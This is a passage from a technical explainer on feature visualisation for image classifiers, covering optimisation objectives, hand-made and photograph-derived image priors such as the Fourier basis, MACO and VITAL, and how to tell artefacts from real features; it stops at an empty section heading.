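# Reading feature visualisations of image classifiers and telling artefacts from real features

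## What a feature visualisation is, and what counts as an artefact

A feature visualisation is an image generated by an optimisation procedure to make one chosen part of a neural network respond strongly. Many papers call the technique activation maximisation. Researchers apply it mostly to image classifiers, which take in a picture and return a score for every label on a fixed list. They hope to learn what the classifier depends on, such as whether its score for "dog" depends on the dog or on the lawn that many photographed dogs stand on. Some of what a generated image contains reflects the classifier, while the rest comes from the optimisation procedure, and the two may look the same.

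### The parts of a classifier

A classifier receives an image as an array of numbers, three for each pixel. The teaching example in *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) is a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 numbers. The network passes this array through a series of layers, each of which computes a new array from the last. The final layer holds one number per class, a raw score called the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. In a two-class network, logits of 5 and 1 give the first class a probability of about 98%, and so do logits of 2 and −2. A class's probability can therefore rise while its logit falls, if the other logits fall faster, which is why people who study a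 single class usually work with the logit.

The classic work on feature visualisation concerns convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies filters (also called kernels), which are small blocks of learned weights. Suppose a filter has 5 × 5 × 3 weights. The layer slides it across the image and, at every position where it fits, multiplies each of the 75 weights by the number beneath it, adds up the products and a constant, and stores the sum. On the 32 × 32 image this gives a 28 × 28 grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values where the patch under the filter resembles the filter's pattern. Six filters give six feature maps, and each map is one channel of the layer's output. The next layer's filters span all six channels, so they can respond to combinations of the first six filters' patterns. First-layer filters typically match edges and opposed colours, while deeper ones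 tend to match larger structures such as eyes or letters.

Two settings of these layers leave marks in generated images. One is stride, the distance the filter moves at each step. A filter three pixels wide has five positions along a row of seven pixels if it moves one pixel at a time, and three if it moves two. Strides above one are usually chosen to shrink the map, but they also use pixels unequally. At stride two, the filter covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7, so pixels 3 and 5 each feed two outputs and the others feed only one.

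The other setting is padding, which usually means adding zeros around the layer's input, often just enough for the feature map to keep the input's size. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) works through small examples. Padding lets the filter sit on the very edge of the image, where it covers some of the added zeros. A 3 × 3 filter centred on a corner pixel covers four image pixels and five zeros. Stacking layers spreads the effect of the zeros inward. With ten layers of 3 × 3 filters at stride one, each output depends on a 21 × 21 patch, so every output within ten pixels of the edge depends on some of those zeros.

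### Changing the pixels and freezing the weights

Training changes a network's weights, a little at a time, so that its outputs on labelled photographs improve. The calculation behind it, backpropagation, yields the derivative of an output with respect to every number that went into it, and the pixels are among those numbers. Feature visualisation freezes the weights and changes the pixels. Write *x* for the image and *f(x)* for the response of the part under study. The aim is to find

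x\* = arg max f(x),

the image with the highest response. The gradient ∂f/∂x is an array of the same shape as the image, and each entry gives the rate at which *f* rises as that one pixel value increases. From a starting image, commonly random noise, the procedure computes the gradient, takes a small step along it,

x ← x + η ∂f/∂x,

and repeats. Here η is the step size. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, who state the problem in just this form, take 1,000 steps per image. For small η, one step raises *f* by roughly η times the squared length of the gradient, so the response climbs until the gradient vanishes or somebody stops the run. A deep network's response has many peaks, and the run generally ends near one of them with no guarantee that it is the highest. The formula promises the maximum; what one gets is a local maximum at best.

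The simplest case is a first-layer unit, which computes f(x) = w·x + b before any further processing, where *w* is its filter. The gradient is *w* everywhere, so each step adds ηw to the image, which becomes an ever stronger copy of the filter. This is the method's best case, because the image shows exactly what the unit responds to. But the response grows without limit, so the problem has no solution until someone bounds the pixel values, and the network does not determine what the bound should be.

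In deep networks far more depends on such decisions. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, show an unconstrained run on the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. (ImageNet is the standard collection of labelled photographs.) The network classifies the result as a bell pepper; a person sees coloured static. Practitioners therefore add regularisation, any constraint or penalty that keeps the image from becoming unnatural, and in the penalty form they solve

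x\* = arg max [f(x) − λR(x)],

where *R* is large for images that the designer considers unnatural and λ sets how much this counts. Where *R*, or some other part of the procedure, builds in knowledge of what photographs look like, that knowledge is the image prior.

The unit, *f*, is the part under study. It may be a neuron (in a convolutional layer, one channel at one position), a whole channel across all positions, a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of channels), or a class output, which gives a class image. *SALVE* (2025) visualises directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses each set of activations as a sum of a few components.

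### A short history

Neuroscientists have long characterised cells by the stimuli that excite them most. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel found a neuron in a cat's visual cortex that fired for a bar of light at certain angles and positions. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues applied this idea to artificial networks. Researchers could already search a dataset for the examples that excited a unit most, but they then had to guess what those examples had in common. Erhan and colleagues instead started from random pixels and used gradient ascent to search all images of a fixed norm (the length of the image treated as one long vector) for one that excited the unit most. They named this method activation maximisation. They trained their networks without labels, on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 patches of natural images. For a given unit,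 nine random starts mostly led to the same pattern, which surprised them. On 20 × 20 patches, the runs no longer converged on one pattern.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the method to a convolutional classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Starting from a blank image, they maximised the logit minus a penalty on squared pixel values. This produced recognisable pictures that each combined several aspects of a class's appearance. Maximising the probability instead gave poorer pictures. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from noise and produced images of bananas, but only after requiring the image to share some statistics with photographs, such as correlation between neighbouring pixels. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) grouped the existing techniques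 into families and published a recipe for GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier.

Those networks are now outdated. According to Li and colleagues, convolutional networks dominated vision from about 2012 to 2020, and transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to relate patches of an image to one another, have dominated since. The method is still in use because it needs only a gradient from the network. Zhu and Cangelosi run it on a vision transformer and three convolutional networks, and *Probing the Probes* (2025) still uses the 2017 recipe to visualise concept directions.

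### Four ways a pattern gets into the image

A class image for the logit "golden retriever" might show a dog standing on green grass, with a dark rim around the frame and a fine, regular grid over the whole image. Each of these patterns probably has a different kind of origin.

| Pattern | Origin | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fine grid | (a) The optimisation or the image prior put it there, and nothing like it drives the logit on photographs | Artefact |
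| Dark rim | (b) The logit does respond to it, because of the network's architecture, for instance its padding | Real, often unwanted |
| Grass | (c) The logit responds to it as context | Real, often unwanted |
| Dog | (d) The logit responds to the object | Real and wanted |

A pattern in a visualisation is a real feature, rather than an artefact, if adding it to natural images or removing it from them changes the unit's response. Natural images here are photographs of the kind the model was trained on or will be used on. Testing the pattern in the generated image can't separate features from artefacts, because the unit usually responds to both there. The grid, for example, probably remained after a thousand updates because it raised the logit, or at least didn't lower it.

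With stride two, some pixels feed more outputs than their neighbours do, so the gradient tends to be larger at regular intervals, which can produce a grid. Olah and colleagues consider this an important part of the explanation for the high-frequency patterns in these images, though they say nobody fully understands them. The architecture contributes to both the grid and the rim, but the grid enters through the gradient, which plays no part in classifying a photograph. Padding does, so if zeros at the border shift the logit, they shift it for every picture the classifier processes.

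Running the same optimisation on a photograph of a school bus, this time towards "ostrich", can flip the label with a change too slight to notice. Nguyen and colleagues describe these adversarial examples as close relatives of the static that classifiers label as a bell pepper. Adding such a pattern to a photograph does change the response, so by a literal reading of the definition it is a real feature. It makes more sense to count it as an artefact when studying what a classifier uses on ordinary photographs, since they do not contain it. Someone worried about attackers would have good reason to count it as a real feature.

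People often use "artefact" for anything unwanted in the picture, including grass. Calling context features "spurious features" adds to the confusion. This loose usage is a problem because the remedies differ. Removing a grid requires a better visualisation procedure but no change to the classifier. Fixing a response to the border requires changing the network's design, and fixing a response to grass requires changing the training photographs. An engineer who calls the grass an artefact may clean up the picture and ship a classifier that still needs grass to recognise a dog.

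The standard example of context comes from Mordvintsev and colleagues, whose images for "dumbbell" kept including a muscular arm. They suspected that none of the network's training images showed a dumbbell without an arm. This inference is reasonable, since a constraint on neighbouring pixels could hardly produce an arm, and the arm therefore presumably came from the classifier. But they reported no test on photographs of dumbbells without arms.

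### Why the picture alone cannot settle it

Each row of the table has another possible explanation that would produce the same image. The grass might come from an image prior learned from photographs, in which dogs and lawns go together regardless of the classifier. The dark rim might be a side effect of randomly shifting the image between steps, a common precaution, if pixels near the edge drop out of the frame and receive fewer updates. A grid in a class image for "window screen" could be a real feature. If the dog logit depends only on golden fur, a strong prior may well supply the rest of the animal.

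You cannot tell from the picture alone whether a feature comes from the unit or from the penalty. Suppose one unit has response *f*, and we visualise it with the penalty *λR*. A second unit has response *f + h*, where *h* is an additional response to grass, and we visualise it with the penalty *λR + h*, which penalises grass by the same amount. Both runs maximise *f − λR*, so they have the same solution, even though only the second unit has the extra response. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point in terms of probability. The penalty stands in for the distribution of natural images, and the picture mixes what the unit responds to with whatever the penalty favours, such as excessive smoothness. If the penalty is hand-made, we know *R* and can repeat the run with a different one. But a prior learned from photographs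 is spread over a great many weights, so nobody can read off how much it favours grass.

Optimisation has an advantage over collecting photographs. A unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch may be responding to either. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. That is a fair claim when the constraints are weak, because optimisation starts from noise, which contains no branch. But weak constraints also allow static into the image, and strengthening the prior brings back correlations like the one between birds and branches.

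Even if every artefact could be removed, the image would show only what makes the unit respond most strongly. Let *d* and *g* be the amounts of dog and grass in an image, each between 0 and 1, and suppose one unit computes *d + g* while another computes twice the smaller of the two. Both reach their maximum of 2 on the same picture of a dog on grass, but on a picture of an empty lawn the first responds at half strength and the second doesn't respond. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, prove much more general results of this type, in which units with identical visualisations respond differently to other images.

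A clear picture also doesn't necessarily mean a strong response. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) uses the same kind of optimisation on a model of brain responses rather than a classifier. Among several runs for a face-selective region, the one that produced the cleanest face did not have the highest activation. A recognisable pattern may not require training either. *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) therefore includes images from a vision transformer with random weights, to check that the patterns in the other models come from what those models learned.

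## Generating the image: objective, starting point and hand-made constraints

Generating a feature visualisation means choosing a quantity to maximise, a starting image, and constraints that keep the result from turning into noise. Each choice removes something from the image, and most can also add something.

### The objective

*Feature Visualization* lists five objectives that a run can maximise: a neuron, a channel (usually its average over all positions), a whole layer (the sum of its squared activations), a class logit, or a class probability.

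A neuron depends only on a patch of the image. Outside that patch the gradient is exactly zero, so the canvas keeps its starting values. Inside it, optimisation adds anything that raises the response, even slightly. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), an article on alternative ways to represent the image during optimisation, points out that the result doesn't show which areas matter a lot and which barely matter. It proposes giving each pixel an opacity, laying the image over a fresh random background at every step, and multiplying the objective by one minus the mean opacity. Because opaque pixels then reduce the objective, areas that contribute little tend to turn transparent.

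A channel objective rewards the channel's response at every position. Suppose a channel responds to eyes and has a 28 × 28 feature map. One eye raises the average response by activating a few of the 784 positions, and a second eye elsewhere raises it by about as much again, so the optimisation keeps adding eyes until the image is full. An image full of eyes is therefore not evidence that the channel prefers eyes in groups. Class logits can have the same effect, because many classifiers average their last feature maps over all positions before computing the logits. For a vision transformer, Zhu and Cangelosi build the equivalent of a channel by aggregating one hidden dimension over all the image patches.

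The layer objective, used for the DeepDream pictures, is less useful for studying a single unit. It maximises squared activations, and the derivative of a squared activation is twice the activation times its gradient. Optimisation therefore most strongly increases whatever is already active, which exaggerates what was in the starting image. To visualise a direction in activation space, *Probing the Probes* maximises the dot product of the activations with the direction, divided by the length of the activation vector. Because of the division, scaling up all activations together does not raise the score, and activity in unrelated channels lowers it.

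With a class probability, the run can succeed by lowering rival logits, and the gradient shows how much this counts. Write *z* for the logits and *p* for the probabilities. For class *k*,

∂ log p_k/∂x = (1 − p_k) ∂z_k/∂x − Σ_{j≠k} p_j ∂z_j/∂x.

The other classes' probabilities add up to 1 − p_k, so lowering their logits carries as much total weight as raising the logit of the class itself. If "golden retriever" has a probability of 10% and "Labrador" 90%, lowering the Labrador logit by a small amount raises the golden retriever probability as much as raising the golden retriever logit by that amount. Simonyan and colleagues gave this as their reason for using logits. Olah and colleagues also got better pictures from logits, but mention that the softmax may instead just be hard to optimise through. They tried a mathematically equivalent form that is usually easier to optimise, and it did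 no better, which counts a little against that explanation.

An image that maximises a class's logit can leave out features that the classifier uses to tell that class from similar ones. Suppose a collar lowers the logit for "wolf" and leaves the logit for "husky" unchanged. A collar in a photograph then makes the answer "husky" more likely, but maximising the husky logit will not add a collar to the class image. Maximising the difference between the two logits is a better way to find out how the classifier separates the classes.

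### The starting image

Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on photographs with the average training image subtracted. They started from an image of zeros and added the average back at the end, so part of the overall tone of their pictures comes from the training set. Most later work starts from random noise. Lucent, a PyTorch library that implements the 2017 method, uses very faint noise by default, which can fail. In its tutorial, one run with the random transformations switched off produced only a grey square, and stronger starting noise fixed it. If a nearly blank image leaves a unit at zero, the unit may supply no gradient to follow.

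In deep networks, different random starts generally lead to different pictures. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) generated nine images for each unit of a network close to AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The images varied more in deeper layers, with a jump at the first layer in which every unit takes input from the whole image. Yosinski and colleagues think the variation shows what the unit ignores. That is plausible, but they picked the displayed images by hand, and some of the variation may only reflect where each run got stuck.

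How much help the search needs depends on the unit and the network. *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, a beginner's write-up, starts from random noise and takes ten steps to visualise a mid-depth channel of VGG19, an older convolutional network. Its only constraint is a cap on pixel values, yet the result clearly shows the same feature as the image in OpenAI Microscope, an online collection of visualisations. Searches on deeper units and newer networks need far more help.

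### Limits on contrast

In a network without normalisation layers, activations rise with the contrast of the image, so if pixel values are unbounded, the optimiser can increase the objective just by raising the contrast. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) sets a hard cap on each pixel's intensity and adds a penalty that rises with the sixth power of that intensity. Both were needed because pixels tended to sit at the limit with the cap alone.

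Yosinski and colleagues multiply the whole image by 1 − θ after each step, for some small θ. This is the same as a gradient step on a penalty proportional to the squared pixel values, and it stops a few extreme pixels from dominating. If θ is too large, the shrinking cancels the progress of each step and the run fails.

They also noticed that pixels away from the main object drift into patterns, since almost every pixel can contribute something to the response. To prevent this, they set to zero the pixels with the smallest values, or those with the smallest estimated contribution, which they get by multiplying the pixel by its gradient. One of their preferred settings zeroes the 90% of pixels that contribute least. Zeroing pixels gives clean pictures of isolated objects, but it can hide whether a dog logit depends on grass. A lawn may contribute a little at each of thousands of pixels and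 a good deal in total, and this rule would delete it.

To choose the settings, Yosinski and colleagues generated images with 300 random combinations and kept four that complemented each other. For the "gorilla" logit, some of the four give smooth images and others fine-grained ones; some fill the canvas and others leave sparse outlines. The network and the logit are the same in each case, so these differences in style come from the settings. Because people selected the settings for recognisable pictures, a recognisable gorilla is weaker evidence about the network than it seems.

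### Penalties on fine detail

A direct remedy for fine static is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. The total variation penalty does this:

TV(x) = Σ [(x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})²]^{β/2},

where the sum runs over all pixels and colours. The exponent β matters. Suppose brightness rises from 0 to 1 along a row. With β = 1, a sudden jump costs 1, and a gradual rise over ten pixels also costs 1 (ten differences of 0.1). With β = 2, the jump still costs 1 but the gradual rise costs only 0.1, so the penalty favours blur.

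Mahendran and Vedaldi saw both effects when they used the penalty to reconstruct photographs from a network's activations. β = 1 tends to give flat patches, and it also left isolated spikes. At this setting, the penalty for a bright square is roughly its brightness times its perimeter, so a sharp change adds least to the penalty when it is confined to a tiny spot. With β = 1.5 or 2, the spikes disappeared and the picture became softer.

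Another remedy is to blur the image slightly every few steps. Olah and colleagues note that blurring is equivalent to a penalty on each frequency. Any image is a sum of waves, and a Gaussian blur of width σ multiplies the wave with angular frequency ω by exp(−σ²ω²/2). A blur one pixel wide leaves a wave 32 pixels long with about 98% of its strength and a wave four pixels long with about 29%. For a slight blur, the factor is close to 1 − σ²ω²/2, which matches a gradient step on a penalty proportional to ω² times the wave's squared strength. Total variation with β = 2 is approximately this penalty.

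This also explains why such penalties remove genuine edges. A sharp edge is a sum of waves of all frequencies, aligned so that they all rise at the same place. If you keep the strength of every wave but scramble the alignment, you get noise. A penalty that depends only on the strengths is the same for the edge and the noise, so it can't suppress the noise without also suppressing the edge. With β = 1, total variation does depend on the alignment, but it still penalises every edge in proportion to its length and contrast. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour, keeps strong edges better, though Olah and colleagues call the improvement slight. It may still blur fine fur or wire mesh. A smooth picture from a heavily penalised run is therefore not evidence that the unit doesn't respond to texture.

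### Random shifts, scalings and rotations

Instead of penalising detail directly, one can require the image to work under small disturbances. At every step the procedure applies a random transformation τ before it computes the response, so in effect it solves

x\* = arg max E_τ[f(τ(x))],

where E_τ is the average over transformations. Random shifts, usually called jitter, work against the grid that strided filters produce by using some pixels more than others. If the image shifts by one pixel, the extra share goes to different pixels, and over many shifts it evens out. Mahendran and Vedaldi explain the benefit in much the same way, and their "tree frog" image has larger and crisper structures with jitter than without.

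The tutorial for Lucid, Olah and colleagues' software, shows roughly how much the transformations reduce the response. For one channel of GoogLeNet, single runs of 512 steps reached 2,420 with no transformations, 1,853 with jitter of two pixels, and 1,196 with strong jitter, scaling and rotation. The last setting also adds a border, which may account for some of the drop. Two pixels of jitter alone reduced the response by almost a quarter, so a good part of the response without transformations probably depended on the exact placement of pixels.

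Jitter preserves a real texture well under a channel objective, because the channel responds to the texture wherever it appears in the image. Scaling and rotation do more damage. A 5° rotation barely moves the centre of the image but moves a point 100 pixels away by about nine pixels, so it degrades fine detail most towards the edges. If a unit responds only to stripes of one precise angle or width, the transformed objective favours a less specific pattern, which makes the unit look less selective than it is.

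### Searching in the Fourier basis

The methods so far change what the run maximises. The 2017 recipe also changes the variables in which it searches. The procedure no longer adjusts pixels. It adjusts the strengths *z* of the waves, scales each one by a fixed weight κ, and computes the image from them with the inverse Fourier transform:

x = F⁻¹(κ · z).

*A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026), which uses this technique to picture a hidden class that an attacker has planted in a classifier, writes out the weight. For a wave of frequency ρ, in cycles per pixel, it is

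κ = 1 / max(ρ, 1/max(H, W))^α,

where H and W are the image's height and width. The maximum only prevents division by zero. In an image 224 pixels wide with α = 1, the longest wave has weight 224 and the shortest along a row has weight 2. An equal change in *z* therefore changes the longest wave 112 times as much. Under plain gradient ascent the weight enters twice, once in the gradient and once when the procedure builds the image, so the ratio becomes 112², or about 12,500.

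In photographs, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and long waves are much stronger than short ones. Olah and colleagues wanted uncorrelated variables of similar size, which generally make optimisation easier. Fourier components are uncorrelated as long as the correlation between neighbours is the same everywhere in the image, and these weights even out their sizes.

Colours need separate treatment because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues measured this correlation in the training photographs and used a 3 × 3 matrix based on it to convert three uncorrelated variables into red, green and blue. The matrix is a very small image prior that makes colour combinations common in photographs easier for the optimiser to reach, whatever the unit responds to.

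Because the weights are all positive, the run can still reach every image it could reach by adjusting pixels, and the peaks of the response stay where they were. Olah and colleagues therefore ask whether the Fourier basis only speeds up the search or also affects which peak it reaches, and they leave the question open. The response keeps improving as they increase the number of steps exponentially, so ordinary runs have not converged and might eventually reach the same peak with either method, which would mean the basis affects only speed. However, the Fourier basis seems to reduce fine patterns even with all other constraints switched off, which suggests that it also affects the choice of peak. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* gives a general argument for such an effect. Each peak is surrounded by a region from which the search climbs to it, and a change of variables changes the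 sizes of these regions.

After 512 steps in Lucid's tutorial, one channel's activation reached 809 with pixels and 1,191 with the Fourier basis and decorrelated colours. The higher activation could come from either a faster search or a better peak.

The two are also hard to separate in practice, because nobody runs the search to the end. Suppose a response has a single peak, and each step covers 1% of the remaining distance for a long wave and 0.01% for a short one. After 500 steps the long wave has reached 99% of its final strength and the short one 5%. After 50,000 steps both have reached 99%. The image at step 500 has almost no fine detail, even though the variables can't select among peaks when there is only one. A published image may therefore lack fine detail only because the search ran for too few steps. To check this, one can run the search ten times as long and see whether the detail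 appears.

### The 2017 recipe and what remains of it

Olah and colleagues made most of their images with 2,560 steps in the colour-decorrelated Fourier basis. They used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each variable to its recent gradients, with a learning rate of 0.05. At every step they transformed the image as follows:

1. Pad it by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
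3. Scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

The high number of steps was partly for appearance. Lucid's notebooks use fewer steps by default and recommend 2,560 only to reproduce the published look. The Fourier basis and the colour matrix are Lucid defaults because they proved useful and stable.

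Current implementations keep the Fourier basis more faithfully than they keep the exact transformations. Lucent keeps nearly everything but uses different numerical settings, and *Probing the Probes* uses Lucent's default transformations unchanged. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025), which studies networks whose modules have no fixed order, runs 2,048 steps and adds random colour changes. Horama, a small library for newer models, replaces most of the transformations with random crops.

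| | 2017 recipe | Lucent | *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* | Horama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier basis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as one option |
| Shifts | 16, then 8 pixels | 8, then 4 pixels | 6 pixels | Random crops |
| Scaling | Up to 5% | Up to 10% | Up to 10% | None listed |
| Rotation | Up to 5° | Up to 10° | Up to 10° | None listed |
| Other | 16-pixel padding | 12-pixel grey padding | Colour shifts, pixel noise | Pixel noise |

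These variations affect how the image should be read. In *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures*, a typical colour shift multiplies or divides one colour channel by 2.7. The run then favours patterns that excite the unit in almost any colour, so the colours of the result are weak evidence about the unit. Horama's crops cover a fifth to a quarter of the image by default, and each crop has to excite the unit by itself, which should fill the canvas with copies even for a class logit. According to Horama's documentation, the exponent of the Fourier weights, 1.5 by default, also strongly affects the picture. In the formula above, raising it from 1 to 1.5 would increase the ratio between the weights of the longest and shortest waves from 112 to about 1,200.

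Some researchers don't use the Fourier basis. *SALVE* adjusts pixels directly, applies random transformations, and penalises squared pixel values and total variation. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies jitter, rotation, scaling and a total variation penalty to an image-generating model, and searches over the compressed code from which the model produces its picture.

On newer classifiers the hand-made constraints often fail. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied the 2017 method to all 1,000 class logits of a vision transformer, making ten images per class. On average, the images had much more high-frequency energy than ImageNet photographs. Fel and colleagues did not see this in older networks such as VGG, and they report that adding more transformations doesn't help. They suspect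 that the Fourier weights stop working in very deep models. This fits how the weights work, since they only slow down fine detail, which still appears if the gradient pushes towards it persistently enough.

### Asking for several different images

A single image shows one way to excite a unit. To see others, Olah and colleagues generate several images at once and add a diversity term to the objective. For each image they compute a Gram matrix, whose entry for channels *i* and *j* is the product of the two activations summed over all positions. The matrix measures which channels are active together, but not where. The diversity term is the negative of the cosine similarity between the matrices, summed over all pairs of images. Moving the same object to another corner therefore barely increases the term, so the images have to differ in texture or content.

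One mid-depth channel of GoogLeNet seems to respond to fur. Its ordinary image shows eyes and downward-curving edges, which could be misread as the tops of dogs' heads. The images made with the diversity term all show fur, but some have no eyes and one has edges that curve upwards. Photographs that excite the channel broadly confirm that it responds to fur, and they include a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur. For a deeper channel, the term brings out several kinds of ball. Another channel's images show cats, foxes and cars, which suggests that single channels don't always correspond to single concepts. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) also uses varied images, to find out which changes leave a unit's response the same.

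The diversity term can also add content unrelated to the unit. Olah and colleagues give the example of eyes, which is awkward because the term also helped to rule out eyes for the fur channel. It can also force unnatural differences, so that the images for the ball channel don't separate cleanly into footballs, golf balls and tennis balls. Content shared by all the images in a set is therefore better evidence of what the unit detects than content that appears in only one. Recording the unit's response to each image separately also helps. If the image with eyes excites the unit much less than the others do, the eyes may be there only because of the diversity term.

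### The choices side by side

| Choice | What it suppresses | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Logit instead of probability | Patterns that only lower rival classes | Omits features that separate the class from similar ones |
| Channel instead of neuron | Leftover starting noise outside one patch | Copies of one pattern across the whole canvas |
| Blank or faint start | Patterns inherited from the starting image | A run that never leaves grey |
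| Cap or penalty on pixel values | Extreme pixels, gains from contrast alone | Failed runs if too strong |
| Zeroing weak pixels | Filler around the main object | Deletes diffuse context such as grass |
| Total variation | Differences between neighbouring pixels | Flat patches and spikes (β = 1) or blur (β = 2) |
| Blurring | Fine static | Soft edges, lost fur and mesh |
| Random shifts | Grids and patterns tied to exact pixel positions | Uneven treatment of the image's border |
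| Random scaling and rotation | Patterns that work at only one size or angle | Makes a selective unit look tolerant |
| Random colour shifts | Patterns that need exact colours | Colours that say little about the unit |
| Fourier basis | Fine static, at least in runs of ordinary length | Missing fine detail, a result that depends on the weights |
| Colour decorrelation | Colour combinations rare in photographs | Photograph-like colours that the unit does not require |
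| Diversity term | Mistaking one aspect of a unit for the whole | Unrelated content such as eyes, unnatural mixtures |

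## Using natural images to constrain the result, and what this adds

Hand-made constraints often leave visualisations of newer classifiers full of fine static, so several groups derive the constraint from photographs instead. The methods range from using a single statistic of photographs to generating the image with a model trained on many of them. Relying more heavily on photographs makes the result look more realistic, but also makes it harder to tell which parts of the image matter to the classifier.

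### MACO: fixing the strength of every wave

Each wave in an image has a strength, called its magnitude, and a position, called its phase. Fel and colleagues fix all the magnitudes and let the optimiser change only the phases. They call the method MACO, for magnitude constrained optimization:

1. Measure the magnitude of every wave in a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet, and average over the photographs. This gives a fixed array *r*.
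2. Choose starting phases φ and build the image x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}).
3. Add a little random noise, crop a random part (about a quarter of the image on average), resize it and compute the unit's response.
4. Move φ along the gradient and repeat, 256 times in their experiments.

Fel and colleagues leave the phase free because people recognise objects mainly by phase. Unlike a penalty on the magnitudes of the waves, MACO doesn't suppress genuine edges along with the noise. It allows as much fine detail as an average photograph has, and the optimiser arranges that detail. The overall contrast is also fixed, because the sum of the squared pixel values depends only on the magnitudes, which MACO doesn't change.

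MACO also prevents the image from having less fine detail than the average photograph. Even if a unit responds only to smooth blue sky, its image must contain the usual amount of detail somewhere. Wire mesh is hard to show for the opposite reason, because its energy is concentrated in a few waves and MACO caps each of them. Fel and colleagues concede that an image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal some features, including spurious ones.

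Fel and colleagues used MACO to make images for 500 ImageNet classes on three newer networks, and compared them with images from the 2017 recipe. One measure they used was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics that two sets of images produce inside a separate network and is lower when the sets are more alike. For a standard vision transformer, the FID from real photographs was 242 for MACO's images and 258 for the 2017 recipe's. They also showed the images to six other classifiers. Depending on the networks, these recognised the intended class in 48% to 97% of MACO's images and 20% to 64% of the 2017 recipe's.

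In a test, 174 people saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and guessed which copy excited the unit more. They guessed better with MACO's images than with the 2017 images, which gave no significant advantage over having no visualisation.

The more realistic images produce lower logits. For one vision transformer, MACO's images reached an average logit of about 5 with random cropping and noise, 8.2 without the cropping, and 11.7 without either. Removing both worsened the FID from 208 to 325.

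### VITAL: matching activations to reference photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) looks for an image that produces the same internal activations as a set of reference photographs, rather than one that maximises the response. For a class image, it uses 50 random photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, it uses the 50 image patches that excite the unit most, each from a different photograph.

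The procedure records a channel's activations at all positions in each reference image, sorts them by size and averages the sorted lists across images. It also sorts the channel's activations in the generated image, then adjusts the pixels to reduce the squared difference between the two lists. It does this for every channel in several layers at once.

Suppose a channel has four positions, and the averaged reference list is 5, 1, 0, 0. A generated image full of eyes might have activations of 4.0, 3.8, 3.5 and 3.2. The procedure pushes the largest value up to 5 and the others down to 1, 0 and 0, which removes most of the copies. But sorting discards position, so the list doesn't record where the eye belongs. Görgün and colleagues found that the method loses local detail, and their Persian cat has an unrealistic structure.

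In ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, the logits depend only on each channel's average in the last layer of feature maps. If the sorted lists match perfectly, these averages match too, so the generated image gets the average logits of the reference photographs. An example in the supplement to *VITAL* is consistent with this. ResNet50 gives VITAL's tiger a probability of 0.861, compared with 0.863 for ImageNet's tigers.

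The method's high accuracy is therefore nearly guaranteed by its design. ResNet50 classifies 99.9% of VITAL's class images correctly, against 29% of MACO's. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, picks the right class for 67% of VITAL's images, 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. MACO's 29% is hard to reconcile with the recognition rates that Fel and colleagues found. The two groups used different networks and image sizes, and these settings evidently matter a great deal, since MACO's figure fell to 2% when Görgün and colleagues raised its resolution from 224 to 1,024 pixels.

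Fifty-eight people also rated images and, in one task, described an image without knowing its class. Their descriptions of VITAL's images were closer to the true class name, with a median similarity more than 0.2 above that of the other methods.

Matching activations also copies the background. If the reference dogs stand on grass and some channel responds to grass, the procedure will add grass to the image, even if that channel has no effect on the dog logit. To address this, Görgün and colleagues multiply each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much it contributed to the unit under study. They compute the scores with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a unit's output back through the network.

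VITAL uses relevance for hidden units but leaves it out of its standard class images. When relevance was added for the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, only the cap and its colour remained, whereas the standard image shows the whole mushroom. The paper describes this as a trade-off between an image that people understand easily and one that is faithful to the model's reasoning. Grass in a standard VITAL class image is therefore very weak evidence that the classifier uses grass.

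### Searching the codes of an image generator

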